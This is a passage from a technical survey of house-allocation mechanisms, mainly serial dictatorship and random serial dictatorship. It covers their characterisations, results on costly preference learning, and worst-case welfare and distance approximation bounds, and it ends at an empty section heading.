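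Pápai's hierarchical exchange rules generalise this. An agent may own several items at the start, and when she leaves, any items she has neither kept nor traded pass to the remaining agents according to a fixed inheritance plan. Suppose agent 1 owns a and b, agent 2 owns c, and agent 3 inherits whatever agent 1 leaves behind. Agents 2 and 3 both rank a, b, c. If agent 1 wants c most, she swaps a for it and agent 3 inherits b. If agent 1 wants a most, she keeps it, agent 3 inherits and keeps b, and agent 2 keeps c. Serial dictatorship is the extreme case in which agent 1 owns everything and each successor inherits all that remains.

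Marek Pycia and Utku Ünver found the remaining rules by adding brokers. A broker controls an item that she may trade for another but may not keep, and at most one item has a broker at a time. Every deterministic rule that is truthful, nonbossy and Pareto optimal works through ownership, inheritance and brokerage.

Neutrality therefore excludes a large family of rules, and there are good reasons to drop it. For example, a housing office may want to guarantee existing tenants a flat at least as good as their current one, which requires treating flats differently depending on who lives in them.

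### When agents must find out what they want

These theorems assume that agents know their own rankings. Bade (2012), in *Serial Dictatorship*, lets them decide whether to spend time or money learning their preferences, as parents do when they visit schools. In that setting, serial dictatorship has an advantage over the trading rules.

Her example has two agents and two houses, k and g. Each agent independently values k at 8 or 0 with equal probability, and both value g at 2. Agent 1 can learn her value for k at a cost of 0.8, while agent 2 can learn hers for free.

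Suppose that agent 1 owns k and agent 2 owns g, and that they swap only if both agree. Without learning, agent 1 keeps k and expects 4. If she learns, she keeps k when it is worth 8 and otherwise proposes a swap, which agent 2 accepts half the time. Her expected value net of the cost is then

$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 2 - 0.8 = 3.7,$$

so she does not bother. She ends up with 4 on average and agent 2 with 2. Under serial dictatorship with agent 1 first, she can always act on what she learns. Learning gives her 4 + 1 − 0.8 = 4.2, and agent 2, who is equally likely to get either house, expects 3. Both are better off.

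Bade proves that when each agent decides what to learn after seeing which items remain, no other rule can make somebody better off than under serial dictatorship without making somebody else worse off. For every other truthful and nonbossy rule, a sequential dictatorship makes somebody better off and nobody worse off for some values and learning costs. The same holds among rules that require all agents to submit their rankings at once.

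Sequential dictatorships whose order depends on the items taken can do worse than other rules in some cases. In one of Bade's examples, agent 1's choice determines whether agent 2 or agent 3 goes next. Reversing that dependence raises the expected values of agents 2 and 3 from 1 to 5 each and does not affect agent 1.

Random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles from random endowments are also no longer equivalent when learning is costly. In the two-house example, random serial dictatorship gives the agents 3.6 and 4 on average, while top trading cycles gives them 3.5 each. The theorem shows only that every rival rule does worse than serial dictatorship in some case, which may be rare. It also assumes that the agents' values are independent, so it doesn't cover parents who learn about a school from other parents' choices.

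### Drawing the roles at random

Ownership and inheritance favour some agents over others, just as a fixed order does. One remedy is to assign the roles at random. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) credits Bade (2020) with the most general result, that randomising the roles in any deterministic rule that is truthful, nonbossy and Pareto optimal gives random serial dictatorship. The equivalence with trading from random endowments is a special case. A designer who randomises the roles to treat agents alike therefore cannot change anyone's chances by choosing a more elaborate rule of this kind, at least if agents already know their preferences.

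Bade's theorem starts from nonbossy rules, whereas *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair* (Pycia and Troyan, 2024; published in *Econometrica* in 2026) starts from rules that are simple in the sense of being obviously strategy-proof. It proves that, with equal numbers of agents and items, such a rule is Pareto optimal and anonymous if and only if it gives the same lottery over assignments as random serial dictatorship.

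The theorem is not trivial, because other obviously strategy-proof and Pareto optimal procedures exist. In Pycia and Troyan's three-agent example, the agent in the first role may take x or y, or wait. An agent who wants z most can safely wait, because if someone else takes z she still gets to choose between x and y. If she waits, the agent in the second role may take y or wait, and if both wait, the agent in the third role may take anything. The first agent can end up choosing last, so the roles do not fix the order of choice. Drawing the roles at random still gives each assignment the same probability as a random order would. To prove this in general, Pycia and Troyan match every draw of the roles with an order that leads to the same assignment.

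Their result also limits what a designer can gain by not drawing the roles at random. If swapping two agents' rankings never changes how likely a set of rankings is, then every obviously strategy-proof and Pareto optimal rule gives the same expected share of agents their first choice. The same holds for the expected value of any other statistic that does not depend on the agents' names.

Basteck replaces obvious strategy-proofness with a condition he calls probabilistic monotonicity. If the rankings change so that no agent has any new item above the one she gets in a particular assignment, the probability of that assignment must not fall. This extends the first step of Svensson's proof to lotteries. Random serial dictatorship satisfies the condition because any order that produced the assignment before the change still produces it afterwards. Basteck proves that random serial dictatorship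 is the only rule that satisfies the condition, treats equals equally and produces only Pareto optimal assignments. Amsterdam's lottery for secondary schools collects students' lists in advance, so it is not obviously strategy-proof, but it meets this condition.

### Exactly when the basic conditions are enough

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with three agents and three items, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that is truthful, treats equals equally and always produces a Pareto optimal assignment. Here two rules count as the same if they give every agent the same probability of receiving each item. Whether the result holds in larger markets remained open until Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, found other rules that meet all three conditions.

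Ben Zaquen and Holzman then answered the question for every market with at least two agents and two items, assuming that everyone prefers any item to none. They also ask whether another qualifying rule can improve on random serial dictatorship. By the standard of ordinal efficiency, such a rule must leave every agent at least as well off for every set of rankings and make someone better off for at least one.

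| Agents ($n$) and items ($m$) | Is random serial dictatorship the only rule that qualifies? | Does another qualifying rule improve on it? |
|---|---|---|
| $n \le 3$, any $m$ | Yes | No |
| $n = m = 4$ | Yes | No |
| $n \ge m + 2$, with $n \ge 4$ | No | Yes |
| $4 \le n \le m - 1$ | No | Yes |
| $n = m + 1$, with $n \ge 4$ | No | Open |
| $n = m$, with $n \ge 5$ | No | Open |

The smallest case in which another truthful rule improves on random serial dictatorship has four agents and two items. If two agents prefer a and two prefer b, random serial dictatorship gives each agent her favourite with probability 5/12 and the other item with probability 1/12, because the first two agents in the order may want the same item. The better rule draws one winner from each pair, so each agent gets her favourite with probability 1/2. For all other rankings it copies random serial dictatorship. If an agent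 who prefers a reports b, the two-two split becomes a one-three split, in which she would get a with probability 1/6 and b with probability 1/3, so she is better off telling the truth. A lie that creates a two-two split doesn't help either, since it gives her no chance of her real favourite.

When there are more items than agents, improvements are harder to find. Ben Zaquen and Holzman adapt a construction by Basteck and Ehlers to four agents and at least five items. For example, suppose the agents rank the five items as follows:

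- Agent 1 ranks a, b, c, d, e.
- Agent 2 ranks e, a, c and then the rest.
- Agent 3 ranks e, b, c and then the rest.
- Agent 4 ranks e, d, c and then the rest.

The new rule makes two of the 24 orders slightly less likely and two slightly more likely.

| Order | Change in probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-2-3-1 | lower | c | a | b | e |
| 3-1-2-4 | lower | a | c | e | d |
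| 3-2-1-4 | higher | b | a | e | d |
| 4-1-2-3 | higher | a | c | b | e |

Agents 2, 3 and 4 each get the same two items in the first pair of orders as in the second, so their chances don't change. Agent 1 trades some of her chance of c for a chance of b, which she prefers. The change applies only to a narrow family of rankings, and it must be small enough that agent 1 cannot profit by misreporting to get a more favourable version. Averaging over which agent plays which role then restores equal treatment. With the probabilities that Ben Zaquen and Holzman suggest, the final shift is positive but less than 1/576, which is negligible in practice. The gain with four agents and two items is much larger.

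Basteck and Ehlers prove that no improvement is possible among truthful rules that satisfy bounded invariance, which requires that nobody's chance of getting an item h changes when an agent rearranges only items she ranks below h. Their theorem covers problems in which each agent receives an item. It does not extend to shortages, because the improved rule for four agents and two items satisfies bounded invariance automatically. With only two items, an agent has nothing to rearrange below her favourite.

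### When agents may refuse items

Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, study how much a rule must waste when agents can rank some items below getting nothing, as when a student prefers a private school to some of the public schools on offer. They measure waste as the smaller of the probability that an item goes unused and the probability that an agent who would accept it gets nothing.

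In their example, agent 1 accepts only a and c, agent 2 only b and c, and agents 3 and 4 only b and a, each listed in order of preference. Item c goes unused when agents 1 and 2 choose first, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders, a probability of 1/6. Agent 1 gets nothing in four other orders, also with probability 1/6, because the others have taken all three items, as in the order 4-3-2-1. No single order leaves agent 1 with nothing while c is free, so the waste appears only across orders, as in Bogomolnaia and Moulin's four-agent example.

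Every rule that is truthful, treats equals equally and produces only Pareto optimal assignments wastes at least 1/6 for some set of rankings. With four agents, or with three items, random serial dictatorship never wastes more than that. Other such rules exist, but none has a better worst case in these markets. Basteck and Ehlers do not establish whether random serial dictatorship also attains the minimum worst-case waste in larger markets.

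### Which conditions would a designer miss?

Truthfulness, Pareto optimality and anonymity all have obvious practical value. Treating equals equally is a weaker requirement than anonymity, since a rule can satisfy it and still favour one agent over another whenever their rankings differ. Pycia and Troyan note that their theorem fails under the weaker requirement, even for obviously strategy-proof rules. The designer of a public lottery would presumably want anonymity anyway, so requiring it restricts the designer little.

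Nonbossiness is harder to justify for its own sake, though with a fixed order it prevents an agent from doing another a favour while keeping the same item. For lotteries, the exact wording of the condition determines whether a uniqueness theorem holds. Ben Zaquen and Holzman require that if a new report leaves all of an agent's own probabilities unchanged, everyone else's stay the same too. With at least six items and at most one agent fewer than items, rules other than random serial dictatorship satisfy this condition along with anonymity, neutrality, truthfulness, Pareto optimality and bounded invariance.

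Basteck applies the condition item by item. If a swap of two neighbouring items in an agent's ranking leaves her chance of getting item z unchanged, the probability of each full assignment in which she gets z must also stay the same. Random serial dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies this along with truthfulness, equal treatment and Pareto optimality. An agent would have trouble noticing a violation, because it may affect only which items other agents get in the draws where she gets z. Basteck considers probabilistic monotonicity the more compelling condition.

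Bounded invariance has no obvious appeal to participants either. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2026), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, group it with nonbossiness and neutrality as regularity conditions, which they use to characterize the remaining rules precisely. They mainly require a strong form of efficiency, in which a lottery must be Pareto optimal for all numerical values consistent with the rankings. Hylland and Zeckhauser's three-job example shows that random serial dictatorship does not meet this requirement.

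The only rules that satisfy this demand, truthfulness and the regularity conditions deal with one or two agents at a time. A single agent takes the best of what remains. Two agents in effect toss a coin, possibly biased, to decide who chooses first. Any probability they leave unused passes to the next agent or pair. Equal treatment is therefore impossible with three or more agents, because when everyone ranks the same item first, at most two can have any chance of getting it.

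## Worst cases when each agent's values are put on a common scale

Random serial dictatorship has few truthful alternatives, so a designer who insists on truthfulness needs to know how much total value the rule can lose. That loss depends on how much larger one agent's hidden values can be than another's.

### Why the values need a scale

An ordinal mechanism cannot determine which of two agents with the same favourite item values it more. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* that, without a common scale, this makes the approximation factor of any deterministic ordinal rule unbounded.

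Random serial dictatorship gives each agent, in expectation, at least the average of her values, and so at least $1/n$ of her value for any single item. Its approximation factor is therefore at most $n$, even when the agents' values are not on a common scale. Random matching has the same guarantee.

*Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* (Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang, 2018) shows that if nothing ties the agents' values together, no truthful rule can guarantee more than a constant times $1/n$ of the optimal total value. In the paper's example, $n$ agents want the same item and no other. If they all value it at a tiny amount, at least one of them gets it with probability at most $1/n$. If that agent's value rises to 1, a truthful rule cannot raise her chance of getting the item, because she could then have gained by claiming the higher value when hers was tiny.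 The expected total is therefore at most about $1/n$, while the optimum is 1.

The two common scales, unit-sum and unit-range, exclude such cases. Under unit-sum, each agent's non-negative values add up to 1, and under unit-range, they run from 0 to 1.

### The √n theorem

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that on either scale the factor of random serial dictatorship grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The factor grows at least this fast for every truthful rule, including those that use numerical reports, and for every ordinal rule, including those that aren't truthful.

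Their proof that the random order loses no more than this starts with the unit-range scale.

1. The lottery depends only on the rankings, so changing an agent's values without changing her ranking leaves it alone. If she has values that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1, slide them up or down together. The ratio of the rule's total to the optimum is then a quotient of two linear functions, so it never rises in at least one of the two directions. It is therefore enough to consider agents whose values are all close to 0 or 1.
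2. The first agent to choose gets an item worth 1 to her. If the optimum is $k$, the factor is at most $k$.
3. In the optimum, about $k$ agents hold items that they value at nearly 1. Call such an agent "safe" while she is still waiting and her item is still available. Each turn removes at most two safe agents, the one who chooses and the one whose item she takes. After $l$ turns, the next agent to choose is therefore safe with probability at least $(k-2l)/(n-l)$, and a safe agent gets an item worth nearly 1.
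4. Adding these probabilities over the first $k/2$ turns gives an expected total of at least about $k^2/4n$.

The factor is thus at most the smaller of $k$ and $4n/k$. This bound is largest when $k = 2\sqrt n$, where it equals $2\sqrt n$.

Adamczyk and colleagues found a more general guarantee. Whenever all values lie between 0 and 1, the random order's expected total is at least

$$\frac{1}{e}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{OPT}^2}{n},$$

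where OPT is the optimum. They track how fast the rule uses up the optimum. At each turn a random waiting agent gets at least as much as the optimum would have given her, and she spoils at most one other agent's item. On either scale the expected total is also at least 1, so the factor is at most $\sqrt{en}$, or about $1.65\sqrt n$. For 100 agents that is 16.5.

### A bad market with 100 agents

The loss can grow this fast because rankings don't show how strongly agents value items, as an example with 100 agents and 100 items demonstrates. The agents form ten groups of ten, and each group has a different favourite item. Everyone in a group submits the same ranking, with the group's favourite first, then the 90 items that are no group's favourite, then the other groups' favourites. Nine agents in each group value every item at about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the ranking. The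 tenth, the keen agent, values the favourite at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0.

If an ordinal rule treats identical rankings alike, each member of a group gets the favourite with probability at most 1/10. The expected totals are:

| | Random serial dictatorship | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten keen agents | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Ninety other agents | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.9 | 10.9 |

The ratio is about 5.7. With 10,000 agents in 100 groups of 100, the totals are about 2 and 101, so the ratio is about 51. Favouring some agents over others does not help an ordinal rule, because every group has at least one agent whose chance is 1/10 or less, and in the worst case she is the keen one.

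*Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) uses this pattern of values. The original proof by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues has the same groups, but the other 90 agents value each of the ten contested items at about 0.1 and everything else at nearly 0. An ordinal rule then achieves total welfare of at most about 1.9, while the optimum is 10, a ratio of about 5.3.

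Honest numerical reports would reveal which agents value an item most, but a truthful rule can make little use of them. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this with about $\sqrt n$ popular items. Each has one devoted agent, who values it at 1 and the other popular items at about $2/\sqrt n$. All the other agents value the first popular item at 1 and the rest of the popular items at about $2/\sqrt n$. Each of these identical agents can expect only about $4/n$, because so many of them share the popular items. Suppose one of them poses as the devoted agent for another popular item, and the rule gives such an agent that item with probability $p$. The lie is worth about $2p/\sqrt n$ to her, so a truthful rule must keep $p$ below about $2/\sqrt n$. The $\sqrt n$ devoted agents then expect only about 2 in total from their own items, while the optimum is about $\sqrt n$.

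Letting agents report numerical values can still improve the approximation by a constant factor. With three agents on the unit-range scale, random serial dictatorship has an approximation factor of 1.5, the best for any ordinal rule. In the worst case, all three agents have the same ranking, but one values her second choice at nearly 1 and the other two value theirs at nearly 0. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reduce the factor to 1.43 by changing what the first agent in the random order receives. If she values her second choice at $\alpha$, she gets her favourite with probability $(6-2\alpha^3)/8$, her second choice with probability $(1+3\alpha^2)/8$ and her last choice otherwise. An agent who is nearly indifferent between her two best items thus gives up some of her chance of the favourite. She cannot gain by lying, because reporting her true $\alpha$ maximizes her expected value.

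### The cost of a fixed order

A fixed order can do far worse. On the unit-sum scale, the first agent's favourite is worth at least $1/n$ to her and the optimum is at most $n$, so the approximation factor is at most $n^2$. A market comes close to this limit if agent 1 values every item at about $1/n$, slightly preferring item 1, and each later agent $i$ values item $i-1$ at nearly 1 and ranks the rest by number.

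Agent 1 takes item 1, which agent 2 wanted. Agent 2 takes item 2, which agent 3 wanted, and so on. Only agent 1 gets anything of value. With 100 agents the total is about 0.01, whereas giving every later agent the item they wanted would yield 99, a ratio of about 9,900. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that every deterministic ordinal rule has a factor of order $n^2$ on the unit-sum scale. On the unit-range scale the first agent's favourite is worth 1, so the factor is at most $n$, and the same pattern of preferences gives a factor of 99.

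| Scale | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| None | unbounded | order $n$ |
| Unit-range | order $n$ | order $\sqrt n$ |
| Unit-sum | order $n^2$ | order $\sqrt n$ |

*Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) notes that an ordinal rule's approximation factor can grow more slowly than $n$ only if the rule is randomized and agents' values are put on a common scale.

### Rules that agents can manipulate

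A designer might give up truthfulness and accept whatever reports the agents settle on. Christodoulou and colleagues measure the resulting loss by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the optimal total value to the total value at the worst Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no agent can gain by changing hers alone. On the unit-sum scale, the price of anarchy is at least of order $\sqrt n$ for every rule, including rules that use numerical reports.

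The argument reuses the ten groups. If all 100 agents are nearly indifferent and their reports form an equilibrium, someone in each group has a chance of at most 1/10 of getting the favourite. If her values change so that only the favourite matters to her, she still has no better report, because in both cases she can gain only by raising her chance of getting that item. The old reports therefore remain an equilibrium, and their total value is about 1.9.

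Random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule both match this bound at every equilibrium, even though agents can manipulate the latter. Under the probabilistic serial rule, an agent can move the item she would get in the optimum to the top of her list. Christodoulou and colleagues show that the item then lasts at least a quarter as long as before, so she can secure a reasonable share of it. Her equilibrium value must be at least what this deviation would give her.

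The best equilibrium is no better in order of growth if the rule lets each agent secure a $k/n$ chance of one of her $k$ favourites for every $k$, as random serial dictatorship does. Suppose there are 100 agents. Ten of them each value a different item at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 90 value each of these ten items at 0.1 and everything else at 0. Each of the 90 can secure a 1/10 chance of one of the ten items, so on average they take at least nine of them and leave at most one for the first ten agents. The expected total value is at most 1.9, while the optimum is 10.

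Dropping this guarantee can help. Christodoulou and colleagues mention a rule that picks one agent at random, gives her her favourite and assigns everyone else according to her report. Its best equilibrium is within a constant factor of the optimum, but its worst loses a factor of order $n$.

### Does the scale create the loss?

Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011), in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, object that results of this kind depend on numbers that are only assumed to exist. In the market with 100 agents, for example, the loss depends on the scale. On the unit-sum scale, a keen agent gains nearly 1 from her favourite, while an agent who likes everything about equally gains almost nothing. The unit-range scale removes this near-indifference, as it did in the earlier three-agent example. Giving the favourite to any member of the group is then as good as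 giving it to the keen agent, so there is no loss.

Christodoulou and colleagues defend the unit-sum scale by arguing that it gives agents equal influence, as if each had the same amount of scrip to spend on items. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues add that economic theorists usually assume numerical values underlie the rankings.

The unit-range scale has bad markets of its own. Suppose 100 agents submit the same ranking of 100 items. For k from 1 to 10, agent k values the top k items at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0. The other 90 agents value only the top item. Giving item k to agent k for the first ten agents yields a total value of about 10. An ordinal rule that treats identical rankings alike has to assign the items uniformly at random, which yields about (1 + 2 + … + 10 + 90)/100, or 1.45. The two scales have different bad markets, but the worst-case factor for a random order is of order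 $\sqrt n$ on both. For a fixed order, the factor grows like $n$ or $n^2$ depending on the scale.

A designer who distrusts both scales could treat the values as distances to be kept small. But Charikar and colleagues show that the approximation factor of serial dictatorship with a random order is then nearly proportional to $n$.

### When every agent values the same rank equally

The bad markets so far rely on agents who rank the items the same way but value them differently. In *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, Chakrabarty and Swamy remove that difference in values. For each number $r$, they take the largest number of agents who could get one of their $r$ favourite items under any assignment, and divide it by the number who get one under the rule. The rank approximation is the largest of these ratios. If it is 2, the rule yields at least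 half the best total value whenever all agents attach the same value to their first choice, the same value to their second, and so on, whatever these values are.

Random serial dictatorship still loses a factor of order $\sqrt n$. Suppose ten of 100 agents each have a favourite that nobody else ranks first. The other 90 all rank item z first, and each of the ten favourites is the second choice of nine of them. Eleven agents could get their first choice. But one of the 90 takes z and the others move on to their second choices, so each of the ten has only about a 0.11 chance of getting her favourite. On average, about two agents get their first choice.

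Chakrabarty and Swamy left open whether the random order can do even worse by this measure. Counting the agents who get one of their $r$ favourites is the same as valuing those items at 1 and the others at 0, so the guarantee of Adamczyk and colleagues limits the loss to a factor of $\sqrt{en}$.

This time the rankings contain enough information to avoid most of the loss. Chakrabarty and Swamy's MaxMatch procedure works in rounds. In round $r$, it gives each remaining item to an unassigned agent who ranks it among her top $r$, if there is one, and it never revises an earlier assignment. In the example, it gives eleven agents their first choice. Its rank approximation is at most 2 in every market.

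However, MaxMatch is not truthful, since an agent who expects to miss her first choice may do better by listing her second choice first. Chakrabarty and Swamy show that a slightly randomised version satisfies a weaker condition, under which no lie can raise an agent's chance of getting her favourite item, a lie that leaves that chance unchanged cannot raise her chance of getting her second choice, and so on down the list. This condition deters lying only if she values each item far more than the next one on her list. No deterministic rule that is truthful and nonbossy has a rank approximation below $n-1$.

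### Values that fall steadily down the list

The loss is much smaller if no agent's values drop sharply from one choice to the next. Bhalgat and colleagues study linear values, where an agent's first choice is worth 1, her second $1 - 1/n$, and so on down to $1/n$ for her last. Any fixed order then achieves at least half the optimal total value. The agent who chooses in turn $t$ gets her $t$-th choice or better, so the total is at least $(n+1)/2$, and the optimum is at most $n$.

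For the random order, Bhalgat and colleagues prove a guarantee of 52.6% of the optimum, a factor of 1.9. This rises to about two thirds, a factor of 1.5, in large markets where some assignment gives every agent an item very near the top of her list. The argument for two thirds bounds the losses of "stuck" agents. A waiting agent is stuck if the item she would get in that assignment is gone and so is everything she prefers to it. After $t$ turns, on average at most about a share $t/n$ of the waiting agents are stuck. A stuck agent still gets her $(t+1)$-th choice or better, so she loses at most about $t/n$. The expected loss at that turn is therefore at most about $(t/n)^2$, which averages one third over all the turns. Some markets reach this limit.

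The same bound on stuck agents yields a guarantee that doesn't use numerical values. For any benchmark assignment, on average at least about half the agents do as well or better under the random order. No rule can guarantee more than about half, because if all agents have the same ranking and the benchmark is a random assignment, only about half of them can match it. The guarantee is weak if most agents do badly in the benchmark.

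The linear guarantee weakens if agents may leave items off their lists and the values fall steadily from 1 along whatever list each agent submits. The factor can then grow roughly like $n^{1/3}$. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents each accept only one item, all different. The other 900 all list the same ten items first, then one of those 100 items, so that nine of them list each one. Once the ten common items are gone, an agent who values one of the 100 items at 1/11 can take it before the agent who values it at 1. The expected total is about 25, against an optimum of about 106.

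### Yes-or-no preferences

Sometimes each agent finds an item either acceptable or not, as when workers say which shifts they can take. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the best assignment then satisfies at most 3 times as many agents as random serial dictatorship. In the worst case they found by simulation, random serial dictatorship satisfied about 4,378 agents when 10,000 could have been satisfied, a ratio of 2.28.

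This guarantee requires agents to choose at random among items they like equally. If they follow fixed lists instead, the loss can again be of order $\sqrt n$. In the market with item z, for example, agents who care only about z can still take the ten other agents' favourites.

The random order also loses value when an agent who likes none of the remaining items takes one that a later agent wants. Adamczyk and colleagues avoid this with a method from online matching, where agents arrive one at a time and an algorithm must immediately match each to an item she likes or turn her away. The method ranks the items once at random and gives each agent the highest-ranked available item that she likes. When the agents also arrive in random order, it satisfies at least 69% of the maximum number of agents, a factor of about 1.45. Agents who were turned away get the leftovers at the end. This version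 is truthful, but it relies on agents to admit when they like nothing that is left, although lying would leave them no worse off.

### Asking for a few numbers

A designer can ask agents for some of their values instead of making assumptions about them. Amanatidis and colleagues collect each agent's ranking, ask for her value for her favourite item, and then use binary search on the ranking to find where her values fall below certain fractions of that value. Their method treats the items between two such points as equally valuable and picks the assignment with the highest estimated total value. It asks each agent a number of questions proportional to $\log n$ and achieves an approximation factor of order $\sqrt n$, without a lottery or a common scale.

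*Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* reaches the same order with two questions per agent. *Every Bit Helps*, by Ebadian and Shah, generalises this to any fixed number $\lambda$ of questions, with a factor of order $n^{1/\lambda}$. Amanatidis and colleagues had already proved that no deterministic method can beat this order. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 agents the factor falls from 100 with two questions to 10 with four. For the factor to stay bounded as the market grows, the number of questions must grow almost as fast as $\log n$. In the methods of Amanatidis and colleagues, answers that are off by up to a constant factor do not change the order.

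However, these methods rely on honest answers. They need no common scale, and without one no truthful rule can have a factor that grows more slowly than $n$. With two or more questions their factors do grow more slowly than $n$, so they cannot be truthful. An agent who understands how the designer uses her answers may gain by overstating how much she wants her favourite.

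## Worst cases when cost is distance

Random serial dictatorship loses at most a factor of order $\sqrt n$ on the common scales of the previous section, but it can lose much more when the aim is to minimize the total distance between agents and their items.

A school or car park with several places counts as several items at the same point. Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues brought serial dictatorship into this setting in *Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation* (2016). Their examples include patients choosing doctors and drivers choosing parking spaces.

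The optimum can be zero, as when each agent has a different item at her own location. A rule with a finite approximation factor must then always find an optimal assignment. Random matching usually fails to, so its factor is infinite. Serial dictatorship always succeeds, whatever order the agents choose in.

### A chain of displaced agents

Suppose four agents are at 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a line, and four items are at 0, 2, 4 and 8. The item at 0 is shifted slightly left, so an agent otherwise equally far from two items prefers the one on the right. In the best assignment, the agent at 1 takes the item at 0 and every other agent takes the item at its own position, for a total cost of 1 (ignoring the shift). If the agents choose from left to right, the first three each take the next item to their right and the agent at 8 is left with the item at 0, for a total cost of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

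| Agent at | Items left | Takes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The total distance is 15. The first three agents were almost indifferent between going left and going right, and each took the item at the next agent's position. With $n$ agents placed in the same way, the total is $2^n-1$ and the optimum is 1, so the ratio exceeds a million with 20 agents.

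No instance is worse than this. Let $d_k$ be the distance that the $k$-th agent to choose travels in the best assignment, and $z_k$ the distance she travels under the rule. When her turn comes, there is a route to some free item. Start with the item she gets in the best assignment. If another agent has taken it, go to that agent, and from there to the item that he gets in the best assignment. Continue until an item is free. The route passes only through agents who have already chosen, each at most once. She takes the nearest free item, so

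$$z_k \;\le\; d_k + \sum_{i<k}(z_i + d_i) \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT} + \sum_{i<k} z_i .$$

After each turn, the running total is therefore at most twice its previous value plus OPT, so the totals after successive turns are at most 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on times OPT.

In the metric version of online matching, the greedy algorithm sends each arriving request to the nearest free server. If the agents are the requests and the items are the servers, this is serial dictatorship in order of arrival. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Kirk Pruhs proved the factor of $2^n-1$ for the greedy algorithm in 1993, before the bound was used for serial dictatorship. Any bound for random serial dictatorship likewise applies to the greedy algorithm when requests arrive in random order.

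### The same line in a random order

Under a random order, the agent at 1 takes the item at 2 only if she chooses before the agent at 2. That agent, once displaced, takes the item at 4 only if she chooses before the agent at 4, and so on. The chain reaches the agent at $2^s$ exactly when the leftmost $s+1$ agents choose in order from left to right, which has probability $1/(s+1)!$. It stops there if the next agent has already chosen, and the agent at $2^s$ then takes the item at 0. The probability of stopping at $2^s$ is thus $1/(s+1)! - 1/(s+2)!$, or $1/n!$ for the last agent.

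| Agent who ends up with the item at 0 | Probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| at 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| at 2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| at 4 | 1/8 | 7 |
| at 8 | 1/24 | 15 |

The expected cost is 3. It barely rises with more agents, because a displaced agent at $2^s$ travels a distance of $2^s$ whichever way she goes, and the expected total is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \frac{2^s}{(s+1)!} \;<\; \frac{e^2-1}{2} \approx 3.19 .$$

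Each further step doubles the distance, but the probability of taking that step shrinks from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4. An instance that is bad for the random order has to keep this probability from shrinking, and placing more agents at each location can do that. A displaced agent finds an item at the next location unless every agent who lives there has already chosen, which seldom happens when many agents live there.

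### At most a factor of n

Caragiannis and colleagues prove, by induction on the number of agents $n$, that serial dictatorship with a random order has an expected total distance of at most $n$ times the minimum.

1. The agents' distances to their nearest items add up to at most OPT. The first agent to choose is a random one, so on average she travels at most $\mathrm{OPT}/n$.
2. Suppose she takes an item that belongs to someone else in the best assignment. That agent can have the first agent's item instead. By the triangle inequality, this raises the best possible total for the remaining agents by no more than the distance the first agent travelled.
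3. When $m$ agents are waiting, the next one therefore travels on average at most $1/m$ of the current optimum, and the optimum for the rest grows on average by a factor of at most $1+1/m$.

Multiplying these factors shows that the expected optimum with $m$ agents left is at most $(n+1)/(m+1)$ times the original. The expected distance at that turn is at most

$$\frac{n+1}{m(m+1)}\,\mathrm{OPT},$$

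and these terms add up to exactly $n \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$. The last agent alone accounts for more than half of the bound. Under a fixed order the argument fails at the first step, since the agent who goes first may be the one whose distance makes up the whole optimum, and the optimum can then double at every turn.

The bound is exact for two agents. With agents at 1 and 2 and items at 0 and 2, the two orders give total distances of 1 and 3, which average 2.

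### Groups that grow with distance

Caragiannis and colleagues also gave the first bad instances for the random order, using increasingly large groups on the line. There is 1 agent at position 1, 3 at 2, 12 at 4 and 48 at 8. Every group except the first has as many items at its position as it has agents, and the first agent's item is again at 0. The optimum is still 1, and still only one surplus agent is passed along the line.

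The chance that the surplus passes to the next group is now 3/4 at every stop. For example, the agent at 1 finds a free item at 2 unless she is the last to choose of the four agents at 1 and 2. The expected cost is

$$1 + 2\cdot\tfrac34 + 4\cdot\tfrac{9}{16} + 8\cdot\tfrac{27}{64} = 8.125$$

with 64 agents, compared with less than 3.2 when the groups do not grow. With 1,024 agents it is about 20.8.

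Each new group multiplies the number of agents by 4 and the expected cost by about 3/2, so the factor grows like $n^{\log_4(3/2)} \approx n^{0.29}$. In 2016 Caragiannis and colleagues used groups that triple the number of agents, which gives $n^{0.26}$. The exponent 0.29 appears in *Greedy Metric Minimum Online Matchings with Random Arrivals* (Gairing and Klimm, 2019), which studies the greedy algorithm, and in the 2024 version of the paper by Caragiannis and colleagues. If each group multiplies the number of agents by $c$, the exponent is $\log_c(2-2/c)$, which never exceeds 0.294, so no other multiplier does much better than 4.

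### Many routes at once

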